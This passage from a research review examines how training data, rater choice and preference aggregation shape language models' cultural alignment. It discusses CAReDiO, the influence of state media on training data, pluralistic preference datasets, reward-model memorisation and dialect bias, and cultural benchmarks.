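Part of this trade-off follows from how alignment and diversity are calculated. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 55% in country B say yes to a question, and one model answers yes at the same rates. The probability that it agrees with a random person is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 for A and 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505 for B, so its alignment averages about 0.51. Its diversity is the probability that its answers for two people from different countries differ, which is 0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.49.

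Another model always says yes. Its alignment is (0.60 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.575 and its diversity is 0. It has a higher alignment score than the first model, even though it misrepresents both countries by leaving out everyone who says no. A measure that compared the full distribution of answers would reverse the ranking, because the first model's answers would overlap completely with those of each country, while the second's would overlap by 57.5% on average.

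The diversity score also has a weakness. A model that answered yes 57.5% of the time regardless of country would score 0.489, almost as much as the model that matched each country's proportions. Nearly all the diversity in this example comes from disagreement within each country rather than from the difference between the two. Some of the untuned models' higher diversity may therefore be noise. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that more diversity is not necessarily more realistic.

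Their results before tuning fit this arithmetic. Among the six untuned models, those with less varied answers had higher alignment, with a correlation of −0.91. After tuning, the correlation was weaker and no longer statistically significant, though six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

However, the models did not train on this scoring rule. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of penalty as pretraining, so a tuned model could in principle learn that 60% of people in country A say yes. But Zhang and colleagues ran the test at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer, so even a model that had learned the 60% perfectly would say yes every time. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities directly, would show how much of the variety in people's answers the model retained.

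Neither the scoring nor the temperature setting can explain the whole drop. Suppose instead that 90% of people in country A say yes and 10% in country B. A model that gave each country its own most common answer would score 0.90 on alignment and 1 on diversity, while one that always said yes would score 0.50 on alignment. When countries disagree, a model scores higher by giving them different answers, even at temperature 0. The 14 countries surely disagree about some of the 31 questions, such as how often people attend religious services. The untuned models' answers also varied much more, though they too ran at temperature 0. The tuning therefore made the models less responsive to the person in the prompt.

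### Two explanations for the flattening

Zhang and colleagues explain the models' behaviour as *majority anchoring*, in which a tuned model gains alignment by settling on the most common answer. On religious services, for example, the tuned models moved heavily towards the most common answer, which 39% of respondents had chosen. All six models chose the most common answer more often after tuning. They also used fewer of the available options, an average of 1.1 to 1.7 per question, down from 2.1 to 2.7 before tuning. People used an average of 3.6.

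These figures support the claim that tuned models settle on one answer better than the claim that they settle on the majority's answer. A model that always gave the most common answer would have a rate of 100%, but the tuned models reached only 48% to 58%. They had mostly settled on a single answer per question, but often not the most common one. On a question about religious services, Qwen3, trained without the American and Australian answers, favoured an option that only 6% of people had chosen.

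Asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents said "somewhat", but nearly all the tuned models gave the answer "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this option is a safe choice because it is close to several others. But "somewhat" would have scored higher under soft accuracy, because an answer that more than half of people give always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

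Earlier research found that training tends to favour *low-rank* solutions, in which a model's internal states vary in only a few independent directions. As a second explanation, Zhang and colleagues propose that pretraining leaves only a narrow space for later changes, and that tuning then squeezes many cultures into that space and loses the less common distinctions.

To test this, they recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for each question and combined them across questions into a list for each model. In most cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons on the untuned model's list were also on the tuned model's list. The neurons that appeared only on the tuned model's list usually numbered less than half of the untuned model's total, and about a quarter in Qwen2.5.

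This is weak evidence for the low-rank account, and the researchers say that it is not a rigorous test of cause. The number of active neurons is only a rough substitute for rank. A model that gives fewer different answers might use fewer neurons, so the drop in active neurons could be a result of the less varied answers. The researchers also did not tune a model on unrelated text, which would show whether any fine-tuning changes the neurons this much.

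Tuning had uneven effects on the people whom the models already represented worst. After training on answers from all 14 countries, three of the six models scored higher for the Nigerian group with the lowest alignment, but Qwen2.5's score fell from 51.5 to 37.6. Without the American and Australian answers, all six models scored lower than before tuning. Removing Western answers therefore did not help this group, although the smaller training set may have contributed to the drop. Zhang and colleagues chose this group because its scores were low, so its results are a poor guide to how tuning affects minorities in general.

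### Choosing a few hundred examples

CAReDiO, which Yao and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has better results. The method chooses training examples that are both *representative* (people in the culture widely share the view) and *distinctive* (people in other cultures would answer differently). An example about tea drinking may be distinctive of China but show little about Chinese values, while one about gender equality may be important everywhere but not distinguish China from Japan.

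A language model writes all the examples. It starts with questions about values, norms and everyday conduct, then answers them in the roles of ordinary citizens, experts on the culture and researchers from abroad. Each answer *y* to a question *x* gets a score for how representative it is of culture *c*:

log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*)

One score measures how much an answer raises simulated judges' confidence, on average, that it comes from a given culture. A second score is higher when the answer resembles the model's other answers for that culture more than its answers for different cultures. The method keeps the best answer, rewrites the question to bring out more answers like it, and repeats.

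Yao and colleagues tuned models for 15 cultures and compared them with untuned models, with and without an instruction to role-play a chatbot that knows the country well. The table gives the average over two tests of cultural knowledge, two opinion surveys and a set of open questions from PRISM.

| Model | Untuned | Untuned, with instruction | Tuned with CAReDiO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5 | 59.4 | 63.1 |
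| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.2 | 59.4 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 57.8 | 68.6 | 70.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1 | 72.4 | 73.4 |

Tuning helped all four models, but the instruction alone produced about two-thirds of the gain in the two smallest and about nine-tenths in the two largest. The larger models seem to have already had most of the relevant knowledge.

Qwen2.5 improved for all 8 countries on the World Values Survey. On the other opinion survey, it improved for 12 of 14 countries, but not for South Korea or Indonesia. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions fell by about 10% for China and 8% for Singapore.

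A few hundred examples produced much of the improvement. Yao and colleagues report that tuning worked with as few as 200 examples per culture, and on the open questions Qwen2.5 reached its best score with 100. So few examples can hardly teach a model much about a country, and Qwen2.5's knowledge scores rose by less than 2 points on average. The tuning probably changed how readily the model used information it had already learned.

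About three-quarters of Qwen2.5's average gain came from the open questions, where another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Yao and colleagues gave their human raters a scale on which a culturally neutral answer gets a 2, however helpful it is, and an answer needs distinct cultural features to get a 4. Untuned models without the instruction averaged about 2. The high scores after tuning therefore show that the answers became more culturally specific, but not that they became more helpful.

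In one published example, a user doesn't get on with their boss. The answer from the version of Llama tuned for South Korea mentions *jeong*, a bond of affection, and recommends honorifics and "ddeokbokki nights", informal gatherings named after a rice-cake dish. A Korean user whose boss is a bully might prefer the untuned model's more general advice. Native speakers in four countries preferred CAReDiO's answers to the alternatives, but there were only three raters per country, and they were judging how well each answer fitted the culture rather than seeking help with their own problems.

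CAReDiO seems to help models distinguish neighbouring cultures. Yao and colleagues tested the models tuned for China, Japan and South Korea on all three countries' opinions. On average, the models scored 5.3 points higher on their own country than on the other two. For models tuned on CulturePark, an earlier dataset, the gap was 2.4 points.

This result doesn't contradict the flattening that Zhang and colleagues found. They trained one model on 14 countries together, while Yao and colleagues tuned a separate copy for each culture, which makes mixing less likely. A general assistant would first have to decide which copy to use. CAReDiO may also flatten opinion within a culture, because it selects answers that the simulated judges agree on. One of its opinion tests counts only a country's most common answer as correct, so ignoring minority opinions doesn't lower a model's score on that test.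 Yao and colleagues did not measure this flattening, but they warn that their method may miss less common or newly emerging practices.

The results depended heavily on the choice of data. Yao and colleagues compared CAReDiO with six other cultural datasets, most of them cut to the same size of 1,000 examples per culture. Qwen2.5 did worse on average after training on five of the six than it did untuned with the role-play instruction. The sixth, a collection that people had written or checked by hand, did better than the instruction with Qwen2.5 but worse with Llama and Gemma. Training on CultureInstruct, which is drawn from the web, lowered Gemma's score on the harder knowledge test from 46.6 to 18.2. Sahu and colleagues filtered ordinary fine-tuning data for cultural items and saw almost no gains.

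Nearly all these experiments reuse existing knowledge. In CAReDiO, a language model wrote the questions and answers, all in English, and people from the 15 cultures contributed no new text. A model that knows little about a culture will write poor examples about it, and Yao and colleagues expect this problem for cultures with very little text. Their results are good evidence that choosing examples carefully works better than choosing them carelessly, but they can't show what a model would gain from text by a thousand new authors.

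### Variety of wording

Diversifying a dataset can also mean including more kinds of words, sentences and subjects. Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Training for Cultural Awareness*, tested whether this kind of variety helps. They gathered 9 to 13 datasets per language in Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, including exams, news, social media and encyclopedias. They measured ten properties of each dataset, such as how often phrases repeat and how large the vocabulary is, and combined them into three dimensions for each language. Then they tuned small Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models on the datasets and tested them on cultural knowledge, values and norms. The study involved 160 tuned models.

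Many of the dimensions correlated strongly with test scores, but the pattern differed between models. For Llama, scores on one Arabic knowledge test had a correlation of 0.85 with the first dimension, which reflects similarity of meaning. For Mistral, scores on a values test had a correlation of −0.77 with the same dimension. With only about ten datasets per language and so many combinations of model, test and dimension, some large correlations will appear by chance.

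Masoud and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test in Arabic only. From each of several datasets, they took three sets of about 2,000 examples: one that scored high on a dimension, one that scored low, and one chosen at random. They tuned the same models on each set.

Selecting for surface variety, the second dimension, made all three models worse than random selection did. Selecting for *low* variety also harmed Llama and Mistral, while DeepSeek did better with it. The first dimension also affected the models differently. Only the third dimension, which in Arabic mostly reflects vocabulary richness, helped all three models. Datasets that scored high on it included Aya and others that people had written freely.

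Selecting for either extreme of diversity could do harm, which may be because it distorts the dataset's natural mixture, while a random sample keeps it. "Diversity" here describes the wording. Masoud and colleagues did not vary the number of countries, communities or authors, so their results are not direct evidence about cultural variety. The results do show that a developer can't assume that more varied text is better, or that what works for one model will work for another.

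### The slant of state-controlled media

Text from a new place also carries the views of the people who could publish there. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) provides the best evidence of this. It combines six studies, most of them about China, where the government scripts some news articles and coordinates the coverage in others.

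The researchers first looked for this material in CulturaX, the web collection that Sahu and colleagues also audited. They compared five-word sequences and found that 3.1 million of its Chinese-language documents (1.64%) matched state-coordinated media, about 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. Material that is rare in the data overall can therefore make up much of what a model learns about one subject.

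Companies might remove such text before training, so the team also checked commercial models. They gave each model the first half of phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of these phrases, at least as often as they completed phrases from the general Chinese web. This suggests that the phrases appeared many times in the models' training data.

In the next study, the researchers continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, on state-coordinated articles. After only 6,400 documents, the new version's answers in Chinese were more pro-government than the original's nearly 80% of the time. *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' article for general readers in Good Authority, gives an example. Before the extra training, the model's answer in Chinese was that China "is an autocratic country". Afterwards, its answer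 was that China was not autocratic and was a democracy.

Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) reports that the state-scripted news produced more pro-government answers than other Chinese text did, so the content of the articles is a more likely cause than their language. The size of the effect is harder to apply to real assistants because, as the researchers caution, models respond more strongly to documents they have seen recently. In ordinary pretraining, the same articles would be scattered among billions of others.

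The slant also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with writing systems similar to Chinese. A developer therefore can't assume that text in one language will affect only the people who speak it.

The researchers then compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* that the original tests included GPT-3.5. Nine people compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each came from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3% of cases. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users.

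Finally, the team looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. The difference was small in countries with a freer press.

Those tests date from 2023 and 2024, but the result holds for newer models. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, describes a repeat of the main studies on his site, solomonmg. In a comparison of 38 countries, which Good Authority reports used GPT-5.5, the correlation between press freedom and pro-government answers was −0.89. All the newer models gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. They also completed far more of the state media phrases than the older models had.

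The comparison between countries cannot prove that state media caused the difference. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, and models may give blander answers in languages they handle less well. An assistant might also infer from the language what its user would like to hear. The China studies give convincing evidence that the training data is part of the explanation, because they find state media articles in the data, traces of them in commercial models, and a change in answers when a model trains on more of them. They do not show how much of the gap between Chinese and English answers comes from these articles.

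The finding also complicates using surveys as a standard. Zhang and colleagues' 31 questions are about whether election officials are fair and whether the political system gives people a say. Some respondents in countries such as Russia and Tajikistan may not have felt free to answer honestly, and a model that matched their answers perfectly would reproduce any answers they changed out of caution.

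*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) presents a collection of 118 million state media articles in many languages, which is useful for studying propaganda. Judged by the number of countries, it would look like some of the most varied training data available, but counting places and languages would not show that all the articles come from state media.

Blocking official news sites would remove only part of the slant. Brandon Stewart, another co-author of the Nature study, told Princeton SPIA that the same phrasing spreads through newspapers, apps, reposts and ordinary web pages. A developer who wants Chinese text without a single dominant voice would have to identify who first wrote each text, and look for Chinese-language authors who publish outside the government's control.

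## Experiments that train models on different people's judgments

Developers can also vary the people who judge a model's answers. Raters are easier to choose than authors. A developer may never find ten million web pages by Angolans, but could hire 500 Angolans to compare answers. Whether the assistant reflects their views depends on how the developer combines the ratings and which answers the raters had to choose from.

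### How ratings become behaviour

In preference training, the developer turns the raters' choices or scores into pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The developer trains a reward model on these pairs until it tends to score the preferred answers higher, then trains the assistant to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant on the pairs directly. Both methods usually assume that people's choices depend only on the difference between two scores. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, then

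*p*(a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*y*₁) − *r*(*y*₂)))

Suppose 100 people compare a blunt answer with a gentle one. Eighty belong to group X, of whom 70 prefer the blunt answer and 10 prefer the gentle one. The other 20 people belong to group Y, and all of them prefer the gentle answer. Under majority voting, the developer records a single pair in which the blunt answer wins, so the reward model isn't trained on the 30 votes for the gentle one.

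If the developer keeps all 100 votes, the reward model can learn that 70% of people prefer the blunt answer by scoring it ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85 higher. But training the assistant on these scores can make it give the blunt answer almost every time. If the assistant started out giving each answer half the time, fully optimizing it would make the odds of the blunt answer (0.7/0.3)^(1/β) to 1, where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 1, the assistant is blunt 70% of the time. With β = 0.1, which is closer to common practice, the odds are about 4,800 to 1.

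Averaging ratings can produce a different winner from a majority vote. Suppose the 70 people who prefer the blunt answer rate it 4 out of 5 and the gentle one 3, while the other 30 rate the blunt answer 1 and the gentle one 5. The gentle answer wins, with an average of 3.6 against 3.1, because the minority feels more strongly. The averages don't show that most people preferred the blunt answer.

With either method, everyone gets the same answer. To serve both groups, the reward model would need information about who is asking. It could then learn that the blunt answer suits 88% of group X and nobody in group Y. Standard preference training leaves that information out, so adding raters from group Y can change which answer everyone gets but can't train the assistant to answer the two groups differently.

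### Models tuned on one group's ratings

Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested how much the choice of raters matters in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. They recruited 1,095 people, about half in the United States and half in Germany. Each person rated five answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, which gave 27,375 ratings.

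All the prompts were about gender, and some were hostile, such as a question about why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". An older open model without safety filtering wrote the answers. For some answers, the researchers told it to respond as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or someone who believes in patriarchy, so the raters saw a wide range of replies.

Men were less likely than women to rate an answer as toxic. Ali and colleagues report that men found the answers 18% less toxic, but the regression results in the extended version of *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) show that this is a difference in odds. If 50% of women agreed that an answer was toxic, about 45% of otherwise similar men would. Black raters were more likely than White raters, and conservatives more likely than liberals, to rate an answer as emotionally aware.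 Americans and Germans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities.

The researchers then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the models' answers. On a scale of 0 to 100, models tuned on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 points higher for emotional awareness than those tuned on conservatives' ratings. Models tuned on White people's ratings scored 4.7 points higher than those tuned on Black people's. Tuning on women's ratings rather than men's lowered toxicity by 3.4 points.

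These results are good evidence that the choice of raters changes a model's behaviour, since the copies differed only in whose ratings they learned from. They are much weaker evidence about which model is better. Ali and colleagues call the higher emotional awareness scores improvements, but those scores reflect GPT-4o-mini's standard. Black and conservative raters had scored the original answers higher for emotional awareness, so models tuned on their ratings may have learned a different idea of it that GPT-4o-mini scored lower. A more direct test of inclusion would have asked Black raters whether they preferred the model tuned on Black people's ratings.

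To check GPT-4o-mini's automatic scores, two experts assessed 50 answers and agreed with the model 85% of the time on average. Fifty answers are too few to show whether the model's mistakes favour one group's idea of a good reply.

People in the same group also disagreed with one another. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, well below the usual threshold of 0.667. A model tuned on women's ratings therefore learned a mixture of views that many women would dispute. The study included only 138 Black participants. Its prompts also covered a subject on which men and women may differ unusually strongly, so similar tuning on questions about cooking or tax forms might make no difference.

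### Keeping, averaging or discarding ratings

The method of combining the ratings had a larger effect than the choice of raters. Ali and colleagues tuned the seven models on everyone's toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and compared the tuned models with untuned versions.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −24.2 |
| Average rating for each answer | −22.9 |
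| Most common rating for each answer | −15.8 |
| One rating per answer, chosen at random | −14.6 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −3.9 |

Ali and colleagues found that keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did. This 8.4-point gap is more than twice the difference between training on women's ratings and training on men's. They conclude that disagreement among raters contains useful information and that discarding it suppresses minority views.

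Averaging worked nearly as well as keeping every rating, which casts doubt on that conclusion, because an average also hides disagreement. An average of 3 could mean that everyone was neutral or that the raters were split between 1 and 5.

A simpler explanation is that the weaker methods discarded more data. Each answer had about three raters, who could choose from five options, so there was often no majority. The researchers broke ties at random, which may be why majority voting did little better than a random rating. Raters disagreed in about 85% of cases, so requiring full agreement left few examples. Keeping every rating gave the models about three times as many labels as there were answers.

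The results for different rating scales fit this explanation. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 24.2 points, compared with 19.8 points when the researchers converted the same ratings to agree or disagree and dropped the neutral ones.

The experiment therefore gives developers a good reason not to discard ratings. It doesn't establish that keeping them preserves minority preferences, because a fall in average toxicity doesn't show whose preferences the model learned. Toxicity also fell less in models trained to be both less toxic and more emotionally aware (15.9 points) than in models trained on toxicity alone (24.3 points).

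### Varied raters with similar answers to choose from

The researchers in that study deliberately varied the answers they showed to raters. Most preference datasets instead use several ordinary answers from one or more models. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) explain why relying on ordinary answers limits what raters can teach a model.

They give the example of a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, while others would prefer a secular one about giving themselves time to heal. If all the candidate replies are secular, a religious rater can only pick the best secular one.

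The scoring formula shows why recruiting more religious raters doesn't help. Suppose an answer's score is *r* = *aw* + *bf*, where *w* is its warmth and *f* is 1 if it mentions faith and 0 otherwise. The difference between two scores is

*a*(*w*₁ − *w*₂) + *b*(*f*₁ − *f*₂)

If neither answer mentions faith, the second term is zero whatever the value of *b*, so the ratings can show how much people value warmth but not how much they value faith, even with a million raters.

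### How far models' answers differ from people's preferences

Zhang and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the answers of 21 models to find out whether real candidates are this similar. They presented the study at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 people each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The 60 prompts were everyday requests, such as "Who were the Normans?", "Help me talk to my mom" and one for a funny wedding toast.

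The analysis used two dimensions of values that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey:

- *Traditional versus secular-rational values.* Traditional values stress religion, family ties, respect for authority and national pride. Secular-rational values put more weight on reason and individual choice, and less on religion and authority.
- *Survival versus self-expression values.* Survival values stress economic and physical security and go with low trust of outsiders. Self-expression values stress personal autonomy, tolerance, gender equality, the environment and a say in public decisions.

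Each participant saw 20 prompts with four answers each. For 70% of the prompts, three of the answers varied along one of two dimensions, either from traditional to secular-rational values or from survival to self-expression values. One answer was at each end, and one was balanced between them. The fourth was the default answer of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, a balanced answer 0.5, and a traditional or survival answer 0. Each person's average scores on the two dimensions gave their position on a map of values.

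People in every country were spread widely across the map. The models' English answers, which another AI model scored, fell almost entirely in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The researchers counted a person as matched by the models if they scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each dimension, and only 41% of people did. The other 59% chose answers that were, on average, more traditional or more survival-oriented than any model's.

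The main analysis leaves out every case in which a participant chose the default answer, so the 59% figure does not mean that 59% of people dislike ordinary AI answers. Participants chose the default 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. Random choice among four options would give 25%.

Zhang and colleagues left these choices out because the default answer usually expressed secular-rational or self-expression values, so including it gave participants two answers at one end of a dimension and only one at the other. When the researchers included it, people's scores moved towards self-expression, but a substantial share in each country still leaned towards survival values. The study is therefore convincing about the range of values people prefer when given a balanced choice, but it is a poor measure of how many are unhappy with the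 usual answer.

The differences were mostly within countries. Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions distinguish countries well in the original survey, which asks about subjects such as God and abortion, but did little to distinguish them here. The researchers suggest that everyday requests are less divisive. An assistant that adapted only to a user's country would therefore miss most of the variety.

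The models' answers also varied with the language of the prompt. In French, Italian and Portuguese, they leaned the same way as in English, but less strongly. In Hindi, some models gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers. The models tested included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other systems from 2025 or earlier, so current assistants may have different defaults.

### Asking for answers that differ

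Developers usually generate each candidate response separately, with some randomness in word choice. This randomness varies the wording more than the values expressed. When a user wrote that they were procrastinating and wanted to chat, GPT-4o began all four of its separate answers with "Of course!" and then asked much the same question.

Zhang and colleagues propose *negatively correlated sampling*, in which including one kind of answer makes similar answers less likely to appear in the same set. They do this with a single instruction that asks a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values". Given this instruction, GPT-4o's replies to the procrastinator included one that treated the urge to chat as a sign of needing a break, one that offered to talk through the task, and one that suggested working for just five minutes.

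The instruction named no particular values, but it greatly widened the range of answers. Across the models tested, the average share of four-answer sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one answer reflecting survival values rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently write such answers but rarely did by default.

The researchers then tested whether wider choices help a model learn different preferences. They used prompts from PRISM, a dataset of varied raters' preferences that Kirk and colleagues released in 2024. For PRISM, about 1,500 people chatted with 21 models, often about values or controversial subjects, and rated the replies. The dataset includes balanced samples of people from the United States and Britain, but 99% of its comparisons are in English.

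The training sets used the same prompts but different candidate answers. One set had separate answers from Llama 3.3 70B, another had PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and a third had negatively correlated answers from Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-4o replaced the human raters and picked the answer that best expressed a target value. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged the tuned Llama 3.3 70B closer to that value than the untuned version. A result of 50% means no overall change.

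| Target value | Separate answers, one model | PRISM's answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51% | 52% | 64% |
| Traditional | 50% | 53% | 82% |
| Self-expression | 59% | 62% | 87% |
| Survival | 58% | 60% | 85% |

These results are for DPO, but supervised fine-tuning and another form of preference training also worked better with the negatively correlated answers. Showing the model ten preferred answers in its prompt was less reliable. For survival values, the smaller Llama 3.1 8B did slightly worse with the negatively correlated answers (43%) than with PRISM's originals (49%).

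Models learned little more from the answers of 21 models than from the answers of one, so using many models does not guarantee a variety of values. Because GPT-4o picked the preferred answers in all three sets, the differences between the sets' results must come from the candidate answers. The comparison is therefore a strong test of the argument about grief, even if GPT-4o sometimes misjudged which answer was more traditional.

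The experiment is a much weaker test of whether an assistant can serve different people. GPT-4o simulated the raters by applying one value at a time, so the raters each model learned from never disagreed. No model had to learn several groups' preferences at once or work out which ones a user held. The "diverse" answers also all came from a single model. If its training data left out a view or included only a caricature of it, training on those answers would probably not improve how other models handle that view. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the benefit only on Inglehart and Welzel's dimensions.

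### A larger set of raters

The same team used negatively correlated sampling to build a public dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% of the comparisons are not in English. The median participant completed 26 conversations, compared with 6 in PRISM, which gives researchers more evidence about each person's preferences. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same answers, so researchers can also see how much people disagree.

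Recruiting a varied group was difficult. All the instructions were in English, and participants had to explain their choices in English, even when judging answers in Hindi or Portuguese. Many people over 55 needed help by video call to use the software. In India, 69% of the participants were men. Only 8% of the Americans had no education beyond secondary school.

The researchers recruited a second wave of participants from groups that were scarce in the first, then selected subsets in each country with a better balance of age, gender and ethnicity. Education remained less balanced. The dataset covers five countries, none of them in Africa, East Asia or the Middle East. The paper includes no test of an assistant trained on the finished dataset, so the effect of that training on users is unknown.

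### What reward models learn from varied raters

Even a varied set of ratings and answers can have little effect if the reward model learns the wrong lesson from it. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, investigated this with PRISM and a balanced, English-only part of Community Alignment. They measured how much a reward model's success on a pair of answers depended on having trained on that pair:

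Memorisation = *p*(correct | pair in training data) − *p*(correct | pair left out)

A high value means the model learned the particular example rather than a rule that applies to new ones. To estimate this value, the researchers trained 25 reward models on different subsets of the raters. Each pair was in the training data for 20 models and left out for the other five.

In PRISM, the reward models' success depended heavily on which of the 21 models had written the answers. The reward models had learned to recognise the style of popular models, and had to memorise the cases where a rater preferred a less popular one. They also gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that did what the user asked, even when the rater had wanted a short reply or a refusal. Raters with unusual preferences are more likely to depart from these patterns, so the reward model is more likely to memorise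 their choices as exceptions without learning anything general.

In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on new pairs from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all these people came from the second wave of recruitment, which was meant to increase their share. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the subjects they discussed that would explain the result. The cause could be their education or something else about the second wave, such as how the company recruited them. Either way, the reward models did not learn to predict the preferences of similar people, which was the reason for including them.

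On politically controversial subjects in PRISM, accuracy was middling whether or not the pair was in the training data. This is as expected from the example of blunt and gentle answers, since one score per answer can't be right for all users when they want opposite things. The result is similar to that of the models tuned on survey answers, which became less responsive to the person in the prompt, though here the limit is built into the scoring.

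The study used small reward models, with about 1 billion parameters, but a reduced version of the experiment with a larger model led to the same conclusions. The analysis found associations between the features of an answer and the reward models' success, but did not establish what caused the errors.

### Ratings of African American Language

Reward models can also treat the same request differently depending on its dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, which developers' filters often remove from pretraining data. They used a program to rewrite 1,843 prompts in the dialect, along with a better and a worse answer to each. A reward model was correct if it scored the better answer higher.

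All 17 reward models were less accurate on the versions rewritten in the dialect, by 4 percentage points on average and by up to 7. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. One prompt asked for the PIN of a partner's iPhone. When it was written in mainstream English, a reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN. When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the model scored the answer with the PIN higher. An assistant trained on such scores could learn to give speakers of the dialect less safe answers, even if many of them had helped to rate its answers.

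The reward models also gave lower scores to the rewritten texts than to the mainstream originals, but awkward machine translation may partly explain this. In earlier tests, speakers of the dialect rated texts from one of the translation tools an average of 3 out of 5 for naturalness. When Mire and colleagues used pairs of texts written by people, 6 of the 17 reward models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, 9 scored the African American Language version higher, and 2 showed no clear difference. Those texts had no prompts, which may have affected the scores. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reward models judge answers in the dialect less accurately than that they consistently give the dialect lower scores.

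Even when the prompt was in the dialect, the reward models tended to favour replies in mainstream English. Mire and colleagues consider this a possible harm, but they do not settle what an assistant should do, and they call for research with people who speak the dialect. Ratings could help settle the question only if speakers could choose between replies in the dialect and replies in mainstream English.

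## Tests of finished models on cultural knowledge, norms and values

Most research on AI and culture tests finished models. Researchers ask several models the same questions and compare the answers with those of people from different countries, usually without knowing what the models were trained on. These tests can show whether a model knows a custom and whether it uses that knowledge unprompted, but they are much weaker evidence of why it succeeds or fails.

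### Four kinds of test

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests everyday knowledge that people seldom write down. Its 500 question templates include "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" For each of 16 countries and regions, five people answered every question, and a model's short answer counts as correct if it matches one of theirs. The 16 models tested in 2024 averaged 79% on questions about the United States in English and 12% on questions about Ethiopia in Amharic. The gap persisted in Tiny Aya, a small model from 2026, but the leading assistants of late 2026 are far more capable, so we can infer little about them from either result.

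*NormAd* (2024) tests models on social norms with short stories. In one, Sarah goes to a friend's home for dinner and starts eating with her left hand, and the model must decide whether this was acceptable. One version of the question names only the country, another adds a general value such as hygiene in dining, and a third states the rule itself. A model that fails the first version and passes the third can apply the rule but either hasn't learned it or didn't use it when given only the country. Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, scored 0.17 on F1 (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) when given only the country and 0.62 when given the rule.

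BBQ (Parrish et al., 2022) tests whether models rely on stereotypes. One item is the question about which person at the courthouse abstains from drugs, which a model should decline to answer because the text doesn't give enough information. Other versions supply the missing facts, so a model can't do well by always declining. Tiny Aya Global scored about 70% on both NormAd and BBQ. A good score shows that a model doesn't guess from names in a quiz, though it might still use stereotypes when it writes a story.

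Survey tests measure cultural alignment by comparing a model's answers with the public's. The Pew Research Center's international surveys include a question on whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 30% of people answered "very good" and 17% "very bad". In the United States, the figures were 4% and 63%. Llama 3.1 8B put 99% of its probability on "very bad", and Sarvam-M, an Indian model, put 98%. Neither model matches the Indian public, or even the American public. The score doesn't show whether a model *should* match the Indian public on this question.

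### Better Danish, but not more Danish opinions

*Multilingual != Multicultural* (Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale, 2025) tested whether a model that improves in a language also moves closer to the values of its speakers. The study covered Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese, and used three sizes of Google's Gemma 2 (from 2 to 27 billion parameters) and three successive OpenAI models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o).

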